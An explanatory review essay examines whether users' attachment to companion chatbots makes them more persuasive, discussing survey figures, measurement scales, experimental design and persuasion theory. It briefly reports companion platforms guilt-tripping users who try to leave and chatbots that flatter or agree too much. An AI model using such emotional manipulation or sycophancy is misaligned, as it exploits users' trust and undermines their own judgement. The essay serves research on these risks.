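# Does Attachment to a Companion Chatbot Make It More Persuasive? Evidence and Measurement

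## What relational trust in a chatbot is, and what it would mean for it to amplify persuasion

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for this purpose, but much of the companionship takes place on general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. For example, a person may start by asking for help with a spreadsheet and later talk about their divorce. *AI-RP* (Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann, 2026), a theoretical account of how people form relationships with chatbots, includes both kinds of product as long as the use is social, "whether intentionally or incidentally".

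A user could form a bond with a companion chatbot because it remembers earlier conversations, adapts to the user, passes no judgement and always answers. It also presents a persona, meaning a stable character, name and manner. Users generally know that the persona is a machine, but Rupprechter and colleagues argue that they also react automatically to its humanlike cues, and that the knowledge and the reactions can conflict within one conversation. A chatbot can therefore feel like a real partner even to someone who knows it is a machine.

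Personas also give advice and state opinions. The question is whether feeling close to a chatbot makes the listener more likely to be persuaded by the same argument. Attachment and persuasion could easily occur together without one strengthening the other, so the definitions and calculations need some care.

### Who uses chatbots for companionship

Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship or emotional support range from 4% to about a third of respondents, depending heavily on what the survey counted. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Use for emotional support is more common among younger adults, at one in five of those under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

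Three months later, a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), counted 27% of US adult internet users as users of AI companions. Its definition was very broad, covering anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of the group had used a chatbot for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI, so a study that recruits only from dedicated companion apps will miss most of these people.

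In Britain, far more people have used AI for emotional purposes than do so regularly. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that 33% of 2,028 participants had done so within a year, but 8% did so weekly and 4% daily (*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults and found that 31% of those who use chatbots at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support.

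*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. More than a third of American 9-year-olds have used a chatbot, according to *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), but that figure covers chatbots of every kind, so we can learn little from it about children's bonds with them.

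The people who matter most for persuasion are those who feel some bond with a chatbot, and they are considerably fewer than those who have ever vented to one. In the Elon survey, 31% of companion users (about 8% of adult internet users) called their AI a friend. Another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that.

### Why persuasion by a companion worries people

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, gives three reasons for treating chatbots as a new kind of persuasion risk. A chatbot can adjust its approach in real time to what the user says. It can shift a user's view over a long exchange in steps too small to notice. And chatbots hold too many conversations for humans to review most of them. With a companion chatbot, the user also comes back every day and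 may believe that the chatbot cares about them.

People also consult these personas about important matters. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 67% of companion users had sought advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, 41% had asked about major financial questions, and 11% had used a chatbot to explore whom or what to vote for. That last group is roughly 3% of adult internet users, and exploring a vote with a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean following its suggestions. Still, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes increases in both the use of AI to research political issues and the models' persuasive capabilities.

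Persuasion is not bad in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people sign up for it in coaching and weight management, and a persona that a user trusts might be able to persuade them to see a doctor when nobody else can.

### Persuasion, manipulation, reliance and agreement

Persuasion is a change in attitude or belief caused by a communication meant to produce that change. With a chatbot, the purpose may come from the company that runs it, an outsider who has instructed it, or a user who, for example, asks to be talked out of smoking. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid having to identify an intention in a machine by judging its output. They call an output persuasive if its manner is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. This definition works for classifying messages, but a study of amplification must also measure whether anyone's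 mind changed.

Manipulation is one kind of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that plants false beliefs. Coercion uses threats or irresistible incentives, so it falls outside persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist. They acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

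An appeal that works through a bond is hard to place on either side of that line. Giving extra weight to a friend's word is a mental shortcut, and usually a sensible one, since friends have some stake in the outcome. With a chatbot the shortcut may misfire, because a program can produce warmth without effort or goodwill. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote that AI doesn't care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does". Yet the same trust could also help someone take an accurate warning about a medicine seriously. Amplification concerns how far a message moves people, and it can help honest messages as much as dishonest ones.

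One also can't judge the size of an effect from the tone of a transcript. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict success in changing either. They also distinguished harm in the process, when a message subverts someone's reasoning whether or not it works, from harm in the outcome, when the person ends up worse off.

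Reliance means acting on a chatbot's advice, whether or not the user's attitude has changed. A user may skip a party out of habit because the persona suggested a quiet night, without changing their opinion of parties. Another may be persuaded to support a policy but do nothing about it. Akbulut and colleagues measured attitude change and action separately. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked with the model or read static information cards, and gave their final stance. They then received two requests, one for a commitment in principle and one involving money.

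Mere agreement is weaker than either. A user and a persona may agree at the end of a conversation because they agreed at the start, or because the chatbot gave in. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their bot at times agrees with them too much. A flattering companion could look very influential in its chat logs even though the user had done all the influencing. But if a chatbot's agreement hardens a view that the user held loosely, that change in attitude strength counts as persuasion where it was the aim.

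### Relational trust and trust in competence

Relational trust is based on a felt bond and a sense that the other party means well, whereas trust in competence is based on the belief that the other party knows the subject. Someone may trust a sister with any secret but ignore her views on pensions, and follow an accountant's pension advice without wanting to confide in him.

Survey answers suggest that people distinguish between the two kinds of trust with chatbots too. Among the Elon survey's companion users, 46% trusted the information and advice they got from AI completely or a lot, while 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. At least one companion user in ten therefore trusts the information highly without agreeing that AI cares. The share could be far larger, because the published totals do not show how the answers overlap.

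In Britain, Enock and Margetts found that between 63% and 70% of respondents trust AI-generated information at least somewhat on subjects such as elections, health and the law, compared with 38% on personal relationships. So trust in a chatbot's accuracy can be widespread without any bond, and it is lower on the subject where a companion's advice would be most intimate. Single questions like these are crude measures, and psychologists have fuller scales for trust and attachment, but the answers still show that "trust in AI" is too imprecise a term for this problem.

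The distinction matters because relational trust and trust in a chatbot's competence are likely to grow together. A person who has talked to a persona for six months has also had six months to check its answers. If its arguments now convince her more, the reason may be its track record rather than her attachment to it. A warm manner might also make a chatbot seem more or less knowledgeable. Researchers who want to attribute the persuasion to attachment also need to measure belief in the chatbot's competence, and preferably hold it constant.

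Attachment is the bond a user feels with a persona, shown by closeness, contact-seeking and distress at separation. The AI Security Institute saw signs of such distress in a Reddit community for Character.AI users, where negative posts spiked during service outages and some people described withdrawal symptoms. In the Elon survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Attachment probably increases relational trust, though people sometimes miss things they do not trust.

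Many researchers apply the term "parasocial relationship" to chatbots, though it originally meant a lasting one-sided bond with a media figure such as a television presenter. Rupprechter and colleagues object that writers often confuse a single parasocial interaction with a lasting relationship, and that a chatbot, unlike a presenter, answers back. This second difference matters for persuasion because a chatbot's words depend on what the user has told it, whereas a presenter says the same thing to every viewer, however devoted.

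### Amplification as a difference of differences

Amplification is the extra persuasion that the same message produces when the recipient has a stronger bond with its source. Calculating it takes four averages: the attitudes of people with a strong bond, with and without the message, and the attitudes of people with a weak bond, with and without the message. Then

amplification = (strong bond, with message − strong bond, without message) − (weak bond, with message − weak bond, without message)

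A hypothetical study might test a message in favour of a congestion charge and measure attitudes on a scale from −10 (firmly against) to +10 (firmly in favour).

| | Without the message | With the message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bond | +1 | +6 | 5 |
| Weak bond | 0 | +4 | 4 |

The message moves people with a strong bond by 5 points and people with a weak one by 4, so the amplification is 1 point. The chatbot in this example is very persuasive, and would be nearly as persuasive if nobody felt anything for it. A researcher who measured attitudes only after the message would compare +6 with +4 and put the amplification at 2 points, twice the correct figure, because the attached users already leaned towards the charge. If the researcher studied only attached users, they would find a 5-point shift but couldn't tell how much of it was due to the bond.

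The "without" groups should still chat with the persona, for example about the weather or a recipe, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the message with the effect of pleasant company. The result can also be zero, or negative if users resent a pitch from something they thought of as a friend. The upper limit of the scale can hide a real effect. If the attached users had started at +8, they could not have moved 5 points.

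Researchers usually create comparable groups by random assignment. A computer randomly decides whether each participant receives the message, so the groups differ only by chance in age, politics, gullibility and everything else. With enough participants, these chance differences average out, and the remaining difference in attitudes is the effect of the message.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it were 4 points in the example, an amplification of 1 point would be 0.25 standard deviations. Other studies report percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If support rises from 40% to 46%, it has risen by 6 percentage points, which is a 15% relative increase. Some researchers also use "percentage points" for changes in the average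 on a 0-to-100 attitude scale. A 6-point change on such a scale may mean that everyone became slightly more favorable without anyone switching from opposition to support.

Amplification is also harder to detect than persuasion. It is the difference between two effects, so its estimate includes the statistical noise of both. A study large enough to show that a message persuades people may be far too small to show that it is more persuasive to people who are attached to the chatbot.

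### Four ways attached users could end up more persuaded

Suppose attached users of a companion chatbot shift further towards its opinions than casual users do. The formula gives a positive number, but there are at least four possible reasons for the difference, and we can't tell from the number alone which ones apply.

A user's bond with a chatbot may change how they respond to the same message. An attached user might read more attentively, think of fewer counterarguments, or be more willing to accept a doubtful claim because the chatbot seems to be on their side. Psychological theories of persuasion differ over which of these effects to expect. In the strict sense, amplification means that the same message becomes more persuasive solely because of how the user feels about its source.

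A chatbot may also write different messages to an attached user because the user has told it more. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people. A chatbot that stores details about a user's debts or a quarrel with a brother can use them to argue for a loan or a reconciliation. That argument might persuade the user just as well if it came from a stranger, so the bond has changed the message rather than amplified it. How much this tailoring adds is disputed, and Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings on personalised AI persuasion as conflicting.

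Alternatively, attached users may be persuaded more because they receive more persuasive messages. If each message moves every reader by half a point, attached or not, and the effects add up without fading, then a devoted user who reads ten in a month shifts by 5 points and a casual user who reads two shifts by 1. The devoted user shifts more even though attachment has not made any single message more persuasive. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because in the framework of Rupprechter and colleagues communication produces attachment, and attachment presumably leads people to communicate more.

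For anyone worried about how companion chatbots affect public opinion or a lonely person's savings, tailored messages and long exposure matter as much as amplification by trust, but the three need different remedies. Limiting what a chatbot may remember would reduce tailoring and leave exposure largely unchanged. Neither that limit nor shorter sessions would do much to protect a user who believes whatever the chatbot says because they are attached to it.

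The remaining possibility is that the bond has no effect on persuasion, in which case making the persona colder would protect nobody. Trusting people may become attached to a chatbot more quickly and also be easier for anyone to persuade. If they shift by 5 points whoever is speaking, and warier people shift by 4, comparing attached with unattached users will give the same results as the table above, including the 1-point "amplification".

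There is some evidence that people who take up companion chatbots differ from those who don't. In the Gallup survey that Gault reported, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but the researchers said their data could not show whether loneliness led to chatbot use, chatbot use affected their social lives, or something else caused both. Randomly assigning the message does not solve this problem, because people have still sorted themselves into the attached and the unattached. An experimenter would also have to randomize attachment, which cannot be assigned directly. The experimenter could instead randomly assign a warm or cool persona, or a month of conversation or a single session, and then measure whether attachment follows.

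## How attachment, trust and attitude change are measured

Researchers who give some people a warm chatbot and others a cool one must also measure whether a bond formed and whether anyone changed their mind. They mostly use questionnaires that psychologists wrote about relationships with therapists, friends or television presenters, later reworded for chatbots. Some questions meant to measure a bond also cover whether the user shares the other party's opinions, which comes close to measuring persuasion itself.

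### Questionnaires about the bond

The Working Alliance Inventory measures how well a client and a therapist work together. Its 12-item short form covers the goals of therapy, how to reach them, and the bond between the two people. *Trust and respect in the patient-clinician relationship* lists the four bond items. The client rates whether the therapist likes them, appreciates them, and cares about them even when they do things the therapist disapproves of, and whether the two respect each other. These items capture perceived goodwill well, but "likes me" is strange to ask about software. A user who is fond of a persona but knows that a program can't like anyone may give a low score, which the researcher could mistake for a weak bond.

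The items also assume a continuing relationship. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* put them in the past tense ("I believe my therapist liked me") to fit a single meeting. The study scored the bond separately from the eight items on goals and tasks, and used the inventory partly as a manipulation check, which tests whether an experimental treatment changed what it was meant to change. Chatbot studies also need to score the bond separately, since a user may agree with a chatbot about goals simply because it is competent.

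The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale mostly avoids the wording problem. It shows seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees, and people pick the pair that best depicts their relationship. *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2015) tested the scale on 772 adults and found that it takes less than a minute. Scores correlated at 0.85 with an index of relationship closeness, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The scale measures how close someone feels but not why, and a user can feel close to a persona whose judgement they doubt.

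Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used the circles in a month-long experiment with UK adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Each week, participants also rated statements from 0 to 100. One measured separation distress ("I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this ..."), and others covered feeling connected, feeling understood and being comfortable sharing personal thoughts. Over the month, separation distress rose while feelings of connection and understanding fell, so a single attachment score would have hidden both changes.

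Kirk and colleagues also counted reliance as a sign of attachment. One of their items asked whether participants had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. That is reasonable in a study of dependence, but in a study of whether attachment amplifies persuasion, it would include part of the outcome in the measure of attachment.

Some attachment scales are now written specifically for AI. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. It separately measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration towards AI. Loneliness was associated with replacing human contact but not with the overall score. Measuring replacement separately could matter for persuasion, because someone who has replaced their friends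 with a chatbot may hear fewer people disagree with it, however close they feel to it.

Dependency scales are a poor substitute for any of these. An accountant who can't work without ChatGPT may feel nothing for it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of these scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence.

### Parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships

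Parasocial interaction is a feeling during contact, such as the sense that a presenter is talking to you. A parasocial relationship is a lasting bond. Either can occur without the other, since a viewer can have the feeling with a stranger in a two-minute video and a fan can keep the bond after a month of watching nothing.

The Experience of Parasocial Interaction Scale measures the momentary feeling of interacting with a performer. Its six items cover mutual awareness, such as whether a viewer felt that the performer "knew I paid attention to him/her" (quoted in *Video-based cognitive-behavioral intervention for COVID-19 anxiety*). It is less clear what the older and far more popular Parasocial Interaction Scale measures because, despite its name, it includes statements such as "I think this person is like an old friend". *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence* therefore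 calls what this older scale measures "involvement", and *Connecting Generations in the Digital Age* adds that the scale often reflects general liking.

*Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 281 studies published from 2016 to 2020. The older scale appeared in 86 of them and the newer one in 13. Researchers in the 1980s hardly distinguished parasocial interactions from parasocial relationships, and researchers still confuse them. Schramm and colleagues sometimes had to classify a study by what it measured because it used the wrong label.

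This confusion can change a study's conclusion. Suppose people chat with a friendly bot for ten minutes, score highly on the older scale and then accept the bot's argument. The researcher might report that a parasocial relationship made the argument more persuasive, when the participants merely liked the bot. Pooling such studies would also mix two effects that may differ. Feeling addressed might make people listen more carefully, and a lasting bond might make them more forgiving of a weak argument.

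Some newer scales do separate out the relationship but can count persuasion as attachment. According to *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale*, six of that scale's 22 items concern sharing a content creator's beliefs and opinions, agreeing with their decisions and adopting their ways of solving problems. A follower whom the creator has already persuaded will therefore score as more attached. The scale in *Adaptation and validation of the Multidimensional Measure of Parasocial Relationships* may have the same weakness, since 6 of its 18 items are about decisions. Anyone using these scales to study persuasion should leave those items out or analyse them separately.

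### Affective and cognitive trust

Relational trust and trust in competence correspond roughly to what psychologists call affective and cognitive trust. A questionnaire needs separate items for each, perhaps "I could tell it something embarrassing" and "Its facts are usually right".

It is less clear whether to control for cognitive trust in the analysis. Doing so helps separate the effect of attachment from the effect of a chatbot's good track record. But *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism* argues that with conversational AI, attachment may come first and raise cognitive trust, in which case controlling for cognitive trust would remove part of attachment's real effect. It would be sensible to report the results with and without this control, and better still to measure both kinds of trust several times to see which changes first.

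### Behavioural signs

People don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 11.8% said they used AI for companionship, but 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs. The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it must depend on how broadly the researchers defined such behaviour.

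Logs can show how often someone returns, what they disclose and whether they seek out the chatbot when upset. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose between saying goodbye to their AI and skipping the goodbye to finish the study sooner.

Session length is harder to interpret, because a user who stays for another twenty minutes may be attached or may just find it awkward to leave. An article from Harvard describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used what the researcher Julian De Freitas calls "emotional manipulation tactics", such as making users feel guilty, when users signalled that they were leaving.

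Lakhan proposes comparing a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant, matched as closely as possible for ability, memory and speed. If the user is equally content with the unfamiliar assistant, they probably valued the service more than the persona. A persuasion study could use the same comparison by having both deliver an identical argument.

### Whether these bonds count as attachment

In attachment theory, attachment requires more than a felt bond. The person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it.

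In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed. They concluded that people form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also objected that researchers use words such as "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences.

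The review's 12 studies are not an exhaustive set, and the records of the original search did not survive, so the team verified each source afterward. A failure to show attachment also doesn't prove that there is none. Dolan notes that Mitchell and Jeon's *Exploring Emotional Connections*, a review of 30 human-robot studies, found that such work rarely builds on established attachment theory. Many studies may therefore never have looked for a secure base.

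In Lakhan's account, De Freitas proposes by contrast that companions can become attachment figures because they seem responsive, validate the user, are always available and simulate vulnerability. The best evidence for this is how people react to losing a companion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Grief is good evidence of separation distress, but it does little to show that users treat the companion as a secure base, and Lakhan calls the evidence for that tentative.

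A scale with "attachment" in its name doesn't necessarily show that people are emotionally attached to AI, either. Neuroscience News describes one that applies the concepts of attachment anxiety and avoidance to AI, but cautions that the findings do not show genuine emotional attachment.

Another standard comes from relationship science. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) lists mutual influence among the features that human-chatbot interactions share with close relationships. This makes the standard awkward for testing whether attachment increases persuasion. If influence is part of what makes a relationship close, the finding that close relationships are influential is partly true by definition.

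A felt bond could amplify a chatbot's persuasiveness without being attachment in the strict sense. The safe-haven function is still worth testing separately, because a chatbot that people turn to in distress will often give advice when they are least inclined to argue.

### Measuring a change of mind

Studies most often measure attitude change with a question that participants answer before and after the message. In the political conversations in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the AI. They separately rated how informed they felt, since people can feel better informed without changing their position.

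Measuring participants' attitudes beforehand as well as afterwards makes a study much more precise. If the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first leaves 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the original variance, so the researcher needs about half as many participants for the same precision. But participants may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or they may guess from the first question what the study is about. Asking the first question several days earlier, among unrelated ones, reduces both problems.

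Attitudes can also change in strength. Someone might rate a policy at 70 both times while their certainty rises from 40 to 80, and an analysis of the ratings alone would show no effect. Certainty can also fall if a message raises a doubt that hasn't yet changed the person's position. Kirk and colleagues collected confidence ratings for some beliefs, including whether AI is conscious.

Ranking tasks, such as the one Schulman and Bickmore used with a conversational agent, measure attitude change without asking participants to rate their opinions on a scale. Suppose a participant ranks equipment for a stranded hiker as map, water, torch, blanket. The chatbot argues for water, blanket, map, torch, and the participant's second ranking is water, map, blanket, torch. The number of places between each item's position in the participant's ranking and in the chatbot's adds up to 6 before the conversation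 and 2 after it, so the participant has moved two thirds of the way to the chatbot's ranking. The score is precise, but few people care much about the order of a torch and a blanket, and their views on a subject like immigration may be much harder to change.

Each week, Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss with the AI whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because a donation costs the participant money, it is harder to dismiss as an empty answer than a stated opinion is. But someone may give £2 out of guilt without thinking any better of the charity. Kirk and colleagues left the results, which would be directly relevant to whether attachment amplifies persuasion, for a separate paper.

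A delayed follow-up shows whether a change lasts. The trial in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) measured distress 7 days after a single chatbot session and again after a month. A persuasion study could use the same timetable, but it would have to track who drops out, because the later results will over-represent attached users if they are more willing to return. Users may also keep talking to the companion chatbot between the two surveys and hear the same argument again. The later results would then reflect repeated exposure as well as persistence.

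### Why rating a message as persuasive is different from being persuaded

Asking participants how persuasive they found a message is much simpler than measuring attitude change, but their ratings are opinions about the message and can overstate or understate its effect. A supporter of congestion charging may rate an argument for it at 90 out of 100 without any change in attitude, having agreed from the start. An opponent may rate it at 30 and still become a little less hostile. To judge the effect on themselves, people would have to know what they would think if they had never read the message.

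Ratings of persuasiveness are a particular problem with warm chatbots, because warmth can change people's impressions of features it doesn't affect. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants whose AI had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version still rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding version. Warmth might inflate ratings of persuasiveness in the same way. A study could then find that attached users rate a persona's arguments as far more convincing, even though the arguments shift their attitudes no more than other users'.

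Such ratings are still useful before an experiment, for instance to check that two written arguments seem about equally strong to people who don't know who will deliver them. But they can't replace the before-and-after comparison with a control group.

### What can distort the results

Participants who are asked about a policy just after a chatbot has argued for it can easily guess the purpose of the study. Some will give the answer they think the researcher wants, and others will resist giving it. Researchers can hide the question among others, present the survey as a separate study, and ask at the end what participants thought the study was about. A control group does not fully solve the problem, since only participants who heard the argument know which answer it supports.

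Politeness is more troublesome because it probably grows with the bond. Kirk and colleagues cite early research showing that people are polite to machines, and consider whether politeness alone could explain the goodbyes in their own study. In a persuasion study, a user who is fond of a persona may claim to agree with it to avoid contradicting it, which would look exactly like attachment amplifying persuasion. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the questions outside the chat, after the persona has gone, and telling participants that the chatbot will never see their answers. Measuring a costly choice, such as a donation, is also a partial safeguard, though some people will donate a small sum out of politeness.

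Ceiling effects can hide amplification or create a false appearance of it. Suppose an argument would move anyone by 10 points if there were room on the scale. Attached users start at 60 out of 100 and reach 70, while unattached users start at 95 and can only reach 100. Attached users then appear to move 5 points more because of the bond, when the difference comes only from the scale's limit. Using topics on which both groups start near the middle avoids this problem. Bond measures can have ceiling effects too. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, comfort with self-disclosure averaged 68 out of 100, leaving less room to rise than the other attachment measures, which averaged between 42 and 50.

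Measuring trust only after a persuasive message can make an effect of persuasion look like its cause. Suppose all participants trust a chatbot at 55 out of 100 before it argues for switching pension funds. The argument convinces half of them, who then think better of the chatbot and rate their trust at 70, while the rest stay at 55. A researcher who measured trust only afterwards would find that the persuaded participants trusted the chatbot more, and might wrongly conclude that trust had made them easier to persuade. Mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, cannot determine from those ratings whether the trust or the persuasion came first.

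Psychotherapy researchers have a similar problem, because patients who are getting better may think more highly of their therapist. *Working Alliance in Online Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxiety Disorders in Youth* measured the alliance after the third session, early enough to limit the influence of later improvement. A chatbot experiment can go further and measure the bond after the relationship-building conversations but before the persuasive message. A gap of a day or two between the bond questions and the message would also make the questions less likely to remind people how much they like the chatbot.

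## Theory and evidence from media figures and human persuaders

Psychologists have long studied why the same message is more persuasive from one speaker than from another. Their theories disagree about how a bond with the speaker affects persuasion. A bond may make any message more persuasive, or it may help only when people aren't thinking hard, and a friend who turns out to be selling something may be less persuasive than a stranger. The evidence comes mostly from studies of television presenters, social media creators and political canvassers, so it can suggest what to expect from companion chatbots but can't show whether attachment makes them more persuasive.

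### When people think little, the source matters more

In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, how a message persuades people depends on how much they think about it (elaboration). People who are able and motivated to think will weigh the arguments, while those who are tired, distracted or indifferent will rely on simple cues, such as who is talking. The source should therefore have the most influence when people think least about the message.

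Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested this in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They told students that their university might introduce a compulsory exam before graduation, starting either the next year or in ten years. The students heard strong or weak arguments for the exam, attributed to either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated by then responded mainly to the expertise of the source.

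If a bond works as the same kind of cue, it should add more to a companion chatbot's persuasiveness when the chatbot recommends a toothpaste than when it advises someone to leave their job. A weak argument for the toothpaste should also do about as well as a strong one if it comes from a well-loved persona. But the 1981 experiment varied expertise, and affection may work differently.

In the model, a source can also change how carefully people think, so the effect of attachment can depend on the strength of the argument. For example, a strong argument might move casual users by 5 points and a weak one by 3. If attached users read the persona's messages more closely, the strong argument might move them by 7 points and the weak one by only 1. Both groups would move by 4 points on average, but a researcher who tested only the strong argument would report an amplification of 2 points, and one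 who tested only the weak argument would report −2. Testing the theory therefore requires both strong and weak arguments.

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) summarises two rival accounts of persuasion. In the Heuristic-Systematic Model, people can use shortcuts and careful reasoning at the same time. In the Unimodel, people use a single process to judge all information by its relevance, whether it is an argument or a fact about the speaker. If the Unimodel is right, a bond should make a chatbot more persuasive mainly on topics where the bond is relevant. "It knows me well" is a decent reason to take a persona's advice about a quarrel with a brother, but a poor reason to accept its views on nuclear power.

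In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, attitudes that rest on a cue tend to fade faster than attitudes that rest on careful thought, so the extra persuasion from a bond might be gone after a month. The Social Action Lab, a research group that studies attitudes, describes a case in which persuasion instead grows with time. When people listen mainly to form an impression of the speaker, as they often do with politicians, they remember the speaker's charisma or expertise and forget the weak arguments. Users of a companion chatbot may well care more about the persona than about its arguments for a particular pension. If so, a survey taken right after the conversation would understate the effect.

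### Credibility and liking

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. People apparently remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source.

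Researchers usually divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, and some add goodwill, meaning that the speaker cares about the listener's interests. Relational trust covers much of trustworthiness and goodwill. If a bond makes a chatbot more persuasive through this kind of trust, it should do so only to the extent that attached users think the chatbot more honest or better intentioned. If a user adores a persona but considers it a flatterer, the bond should not make it more persuasive.

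Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2022) also kept the message the same, and found that political leaders changed people's beliefs about immigration when the message was unexpected and people saw its source as reliable. They interpret this as Bayesian updating, in which people revise a belief by as much as the new evidence warrants. A message that people expect from a speaker carries little information. By the same logic, a companion that praises every plan its user proposes should have little influence when it praises another one, but considerable influence when it objects.

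Liking is different from credibility, because people sometimes go along with a friend whose judgement they don't think much of. Fritz Heider's balance theory explains this by a preference for consistency. People find it uncomfortable to like someone and dislike what they stand for, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing their view of either one. So when a persona defends a congestion charge, a user who is fond of the persona but opposes the charge may come to see the charge more favourably, or may like the persona less. Liking the persona less is more likely if the user feels strongly about the charge. A study that measures the bond only before the message would miss this drop in liking.

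### Lower resistance or greater suspicion

People often resist persuasion even when the arguments are good. They may silently argue back or feel reactance, which is annoyance at being told what to do and a wish to do the opposite. Emily Moyer-Gusé argued in *Toward a Theory of Entertainment Persuasion* (2008) that involvement with a story and its characters can weaken this resistance. A viewer who sees a character as a friend is less likely to feel lectured when the character has a cancer test.

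Moyer-Gusé and Nabi tested the theory in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* (2010) by comparing a television drama about teenage pregnancy with a news-style programme on the same subject. The drama reduced reactance partly by encouraging parasocial interaction with the characters. Identification with a character, in which viewers imagine being that person, reduced arguing back. But viewers who were more absorbed in the story argued back more, which the theory did not predict.

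If a bond with a chatbot works in the same way, attached users should report less annoyance and think of fewer objections. Attachment should also increase persuasion most among people who start out opposed, because people with no objections have no resistance to lower. One important difference is that a drama hides its message inside a plot, whereas a persona that tells a user to stop drinking is openly trying to change their behaviour.

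In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn over their lives how persuaders operate and use this knowledge to defend themselves. Once people recognise a tactic, they may reinterpret the persuader's earlier behaviour. For example, if a neighbour makes three friendly visits and brings a timeshare brochure on the fourth, the earlier visits may seem like part of a sales pitch.

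Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (2000) that people judged a flattering salesperson less sincere when the ulterior motive was easy to see. People busy with another task were less likely to infer that motive. A companion chatbot is well placed to escape suspicion because most conversations with it have nothing to do with selling.

The theory implies that attachment should make a companion chatbot less persuasive, or at least add less to its persuasiveness, once users learn that somebody else benefits from its advice. A researcher could have the persona recommend the same savings account to all users and tell half of them that the bank had paid for the recommendation. If attached users feel betrayed, they should react to the disclosure more strongly than casual users. Moyer-Gusé's theory could then be right about advice that seems to be offered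 for the user's sake, and the Persuasion Knowledge Model about advice that doesn't.

### Whether these theories apply to machines

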